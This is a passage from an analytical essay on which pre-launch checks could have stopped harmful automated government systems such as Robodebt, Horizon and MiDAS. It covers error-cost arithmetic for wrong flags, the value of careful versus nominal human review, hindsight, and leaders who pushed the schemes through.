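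What the pilot measures also matters. Scott Britton, one of Robodebt's designers, told the anti-corruption investigators that the online system had been developed far too hastily. The unresolved problems he listed were unfinished software, poor communication with recipients and the many people who could not deal with the department online. He resisted pressure to launch, went on leave, and then learned that the department had ended the pilot and gone live. He dated this to September 2016, but the Ombudsman's office dates the launch to July. A stop rule based on his list would have delayed the scheme. But the list did not include averaging, so the scheme would have passed once the department had fixed the other problems.

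For Horizon, a contractual right to see the supplier's records looks like the most useful of the six checks. Some Fujitsu staff knew before the rollout that the system could show false losses, and the company kept a log of known errors throughout. The Post Office would have needed to read that log for as long as it prosecuted people, because later releases introduced new faults. The same right would have done little for the other three agencies, which wrote their own harmful rules or ran the model themselves.

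An outside body with a veto would have helped only if it had questioned whether the information behind the decisions was adequate. The Ombudsman's office examined Robodebt in 2017. In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues from the office described the debts as "accurate decisions, based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. They knew that officers used to ask employers for payroll records and that the new system did not, a choice they called "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system". But they measured accuracy against the information the department had chosen to collect. With a veto, the office would probably have required clearer letters and a visible helpline number, and then let the scheme start.

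### The price of a wrong flag

An error-cost calculation uses the gain from a correct flag (*B*), such as a recovered overpayment; the harm from a wrong flag to both the person and the agency (*C*); and the precision (*p*), which is the share of flags that are correct. If the agency acts on every flag automatically, the average flag is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive only when *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

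| Precision | Most that a wrong flag can cost | If a correct flag gains $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7.5% of *B* | $75 |
| 15% | 18% of *B* | $176 |
| 50% | 100% of *B* | $1,000 |
| 90% | 900% of *B* | $9,000 |

About 7% of MiDAS's automated fraud findings survived the agency's first review, and 15% survived the full one. At 7% precision, a system makes 93 wrong flags for every seven correct ones, so its benefits outweigh its harms only if the harm of a wrong flag (*C*) is less than 7 ÷ 93, or about 7.5%, of the benefit of a correct one (*B*).

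A wrong accusation usually costs more than that. Suppose an appeal takes $200 of staff time and ten hours of the accused person's time, valued at $25 an hour. *C* is then $450, without counting fear or a missed rent payment, and with *B* at $1,000 the agency needs a precision above 31%. If the person never appeals and pays a false debt of $1,000, *C* is at least $1,000 and the required precision rises to at least 50%. The second case is more realistic for Robodebt, since Carney puts the share of its debts that reached the tribunal at one in 2,000. Carney also cites sociological research going back to the 1960s to argue that people living on very little may feel an accusation or a debt more deeply than others. If so, a standard figure for *C* based on average earners would be too low for most people on benefits.

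Robodebt's savings target and Michigan's penalty fund counted a false debt as a gain if the person paid it. If *C* is a gain, the sum is positive at any precision, including zero. The information-systems researchers Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2024) write in *Robodebt* that organisations tend to put the sponsor's interests first and commonly ignore affected people who have no power over the project. It would be sensible to have someone other than the sponsor estimate *C*, and to publish the estimate.

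Precision is hard to estimate because some mistakes never become visible. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) discusses the example of a parole system that replaces COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, with a new algorithm. Officials can observe a difference between the two only when the new algorithm leads to someone's release, COMPAS would have advised against it, and the person then commits a serious crime. If officials run both tools together, they can also observe cases in which the new one would have kept a future offender in prison.

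Benefit agencies also can't tell whether a flag was correct when the person never replies, so they can estimate precision only by fully investigating a random sample of flags. A debt calculated by averaging income would still have been unlawful even if it passed this calculation, which can therefore supplement the legal check but not replace it.

### What a human reviewer changes

Agencies often respond to complaints about precision by promising that an official will review every flag. Review helps only to the extent that the official upholds a larger share of correct flags (*s*) than of wrong flags (*w*). It multiplies the highest tolerable *C* by *s* ÷ *w*.

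In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flags at 7% precision, 70 are correct and 930 are wrong. A careful reviewer upholds 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. A nominal reviewer, who has no time or no other evidence, upholds 90% of both.

| | Correct flags acted on | Wrong flags acted on | Precision | Most that a wrong flag can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 70 | 930 | 7% | 7.5% of *B* |
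| Careful review | 63 | 93 | 40% | 68% of *B* |
| Nominal review | 63 | 837 | 7% | 7.5% of *B* |

With *B* at $1,000 and *C* at $450, acting on these flags without review loses about $349,000. Careful review turns that loss into a gain of about $21,000 before paying the reviewers. That is $21 for each of the 1,000 files, which pays for well under an hour of an official's time, so even careful review may not make a flag this imprecise worth using. Nominal review adds the cost of the reviewers without improving precision, and gives the agency a reason to say that a person decided.

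Field evidence suggests that careful review is possible. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child protection experiment in which social workers could see a risk score and were free to overrule it. Among children with a high score of 20 whom workers decided not to investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when workers could not see the scores, but only 0.1 above when they could. The workers who overruled a high score had evidently noticed something the algorithm had missed, and the study found that forcing an investigation of every high-scoring child would have added little. The study measured harm that workers failed to catch, though, and avoiding false accusations may call for different habits.

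Zick and colleagues also point to research showing that users over-rely on algorithmic recommendations, sometimes because the system seems intelligent and sometimes because agreeing saves effort. The failed systems made this worse because reviewers lacked information they needed. Dutch civil servants did not know why a file had scored highly, and Robodebt staff could still raise a debt from averaged income after a manual step was restored in 2017.

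An agency can test whether its reviewers catch the system's mistakes by mixing settled cases, unmarked, into their queue. If the reviewers uphold wrong flags about as often as correct ones, they are adding nothing, and the agency should calculate as though the system acted alone.

### Hindsight

People who worked on these systems often reply that the faults are obvious only in hindsight. For Robodebt they have some evidence. On 22 June 2016 a tribunal member upheld an averaged debt and wrote that averaging was the only way to calculate it, although another recent decision had gone against the department because fortnightly pay details were missing. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also accepted that Britton and his colleague Jason Ryman honestly believed the scheme assessed income in the same way as before.

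The first of the three conditions guards against hindsight by counting only what officials could have known before launch. Human Services' own staff instructions easily meet this condition. On 3 June 2016, officials were emailing each other an extract from them as support for the scheme. The extract allowed averaging only after staff had tried every other means, and it stated that averaging over 12 months would give a wrong result for someone who had worked for part of the year and was due the full rate for the rest.

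Government data also showed that few benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income over the financial year. Peter Whiteford's analysis on Austaxpolicy put the share at fewer than 3% for youth payments, about 5% for the main unemployment payment and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight. Whiteford did this analysis for the royal commission in 2023, but the data came from Social Services, and four of the nine financial years it covered had ended before Cabinet approved the scheme.

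Raising the legal question did not require special insight either. Barry Jackson, whose background was in property and procurement, was acting head of Human Services for about two weeks around the new year of 2017. When colleagues told him the department had always used averaging, he asked them for the legal authority, as he said he always did when he heard that answer.

The defence that a failure was obvious only in hindsight is stronger in other cases. Nobody in 1999 could have tested software that programmers had not yet written, and Dutch officials could cite rulings by the highest court for benefit cases. MiDAS is closer to Robodebt, because anyone could have compared its rules with the legal definition of fraud before the first accusation went out.

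### Learning only from failures

Checks also produce false positives. Suppose governments put forward 100 automated systems, five of which would do serious harm, and a check stops four of those five but also ten of the 95 sound ones. Only 29% of the 14 stopped projects would have done serious harm. By the same error-cost rule, the check is worth having if a needless stop does less than 40% as much harm as a justified one prevents.

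The figure of ten sound projects is invented, and an inquiry into a disaster cannot supply the real one because it examines no sound projects. Haste, thin legal advice and missing documents may be just as common among systems that work well, so the condition may be harder to meet than it seems from Robodebt alone.

A fair estimate needs a reference class, which is a list of projects chosen without regard to how they turned out. Independent assurance reviewers, such as those who run the British gate reviews, could compile one because they also see projects that go well. If they recorded which checks each project had undergone and what happened in its first two years, someone could estimate how often the checks miss failures and how often they flag sound projects.

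The objection weakens any claim that all six checks should be compulsory for every project, and it is a reason to start with the cheap ones. It does not weaken the narrower claim that a particular test would have revealed a particular fault. For example, averaging gives wrong answers for people with uneven earnings whether or not other departments run good systems.

### Leaders who wanted the result

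A harder problem is that the people who could have stopped these systems often wanted them. The royal commissioner thought prevention would depend on the will of the government of the day, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Mulgan's *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (2024) describes domineering leaders, a culture that did not welcome bad news, and senior officials who did not press for an independent legal opinion.

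In January 2017, as the scheme came under attack in the press, the manager Karen Harfield suggested declaring a major incident so that the department could re-examine its original assumptions. She testified to the anti-corruption investigators that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary, angrily rejected this and told her to do as she was told. Two months earlier, a department lawyer had recommended cancelling a disputed debt of $2,495 in full. The lawyer advised that defending the debt would cost more than the debt itself, but also that a hearing might bring up the averaging process.

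Some checks are easier for a determined manager to defeat than others. A test result in a project file is easy to ignore. A legal opinion that must accompany the proposal is harder to suppress, because the proposal also goes to the finance department and other ministers, who may ask why the opinion is missing. A veto held by another organisation is harder still to get around. Carney goes furthest and thinks public hearings before an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably be adequate protection.

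Carney also explains why governments have never seriously considered such hearings. They cost money and take time, and governments do not publicise a measure in advance when it is meant to save billions. By the time anyone outside hears of it, the budget already depends on the savings. As a fallback, Carney proposes that governments commit to starting any such scheme as a trial that officials can change, with the finance department accepting that the savings may shrink. That seems achievable, and it would have removed the pressure that made Robodebt's legal problem so awkward to raise. A trial would not stop a cabinet that knew a scheme was inaccurate and wanted it anyway. That needs a political or judicial remedy, and a check can at most ensure that ministers cannot later claim they did not know.

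### Checks that become paperwork

Human Services had plenty of guidance on automating official decisions. An advisory council published 27 principles in 2004, and the department sat on the working group that turned them into a practical guide in 2007, as Meers and colleagues recount. In August 2016 the department circulated a recorded conversation in which staff heard that its lawyers had been involved "from day one", but anti-corruption investigators later found that the branch responsible had failed to involve them properly.

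A requirement to "consider accuracy" or "consult legal" invites box-ticking, since almost any meeting satisfies it. Officials find it harder to fake a number or a document that someone else can compare with the facts. The form could require them to state what share of 500 settled cases came out differently, which section of the Act permits the calculation, and who gave that legal opinion and when. Human Services already had an answer to the first question in 2014.

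Impact assessments can also fail by sorting systems into risk levels according to how serious a single decision looks. Carney's example is a long-running error in how Australia's benefit computers split earnings that fell across two payment fortnights. Each mistake was small, but there were at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. Carney concludes that risk levels have no place in welfare. A less drastic remedy would be to set the level by the expected total, which is the number of decisions multiplied by the error rate and by *C*. An agency would then have to estimate an error rate before calling a system low-risk, which most current forms do not require.

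### The cost of waiting

Checks take time, and delays can also hurt people, as the late Dutch checks on applications did. A government whose payroll system is about to fail cannot test its replacement indefinitely.

For Robodebt, though, the delay would have been short and cheap. Staff already had the comparison with manual cases, and the lawyers had taken six days to answer the recovery-fee question. Tracing a sample of recipients who had not replied would have taken longer, perhaps a few months. The scheme saved only about A$50 million a year on average, so even a year's delay would have cost far less than the scheme eventually lost. Some of the alleged debts were already more than four years old.

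The haste came from the budget calendar. Tenille Collins, a director in Human Services, told the royal commission that on 8 December 2014 her team was still revising the process it proposed to test, and that a draft policy proposal existed by 10 December. She called this "highly unusual", according to The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed royal commission hears* (2023). Mulgan thinks the hurry also defeated ministers' aims, since the scheme never came close to its savings target.

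Where delay is expensive, an agency can launch the harmless part first. Human Services could have sent the letters, corrected the records of people who replied with payslips, and held off raising debts against people who did not reply until it had traced enough of them to know what they owed.
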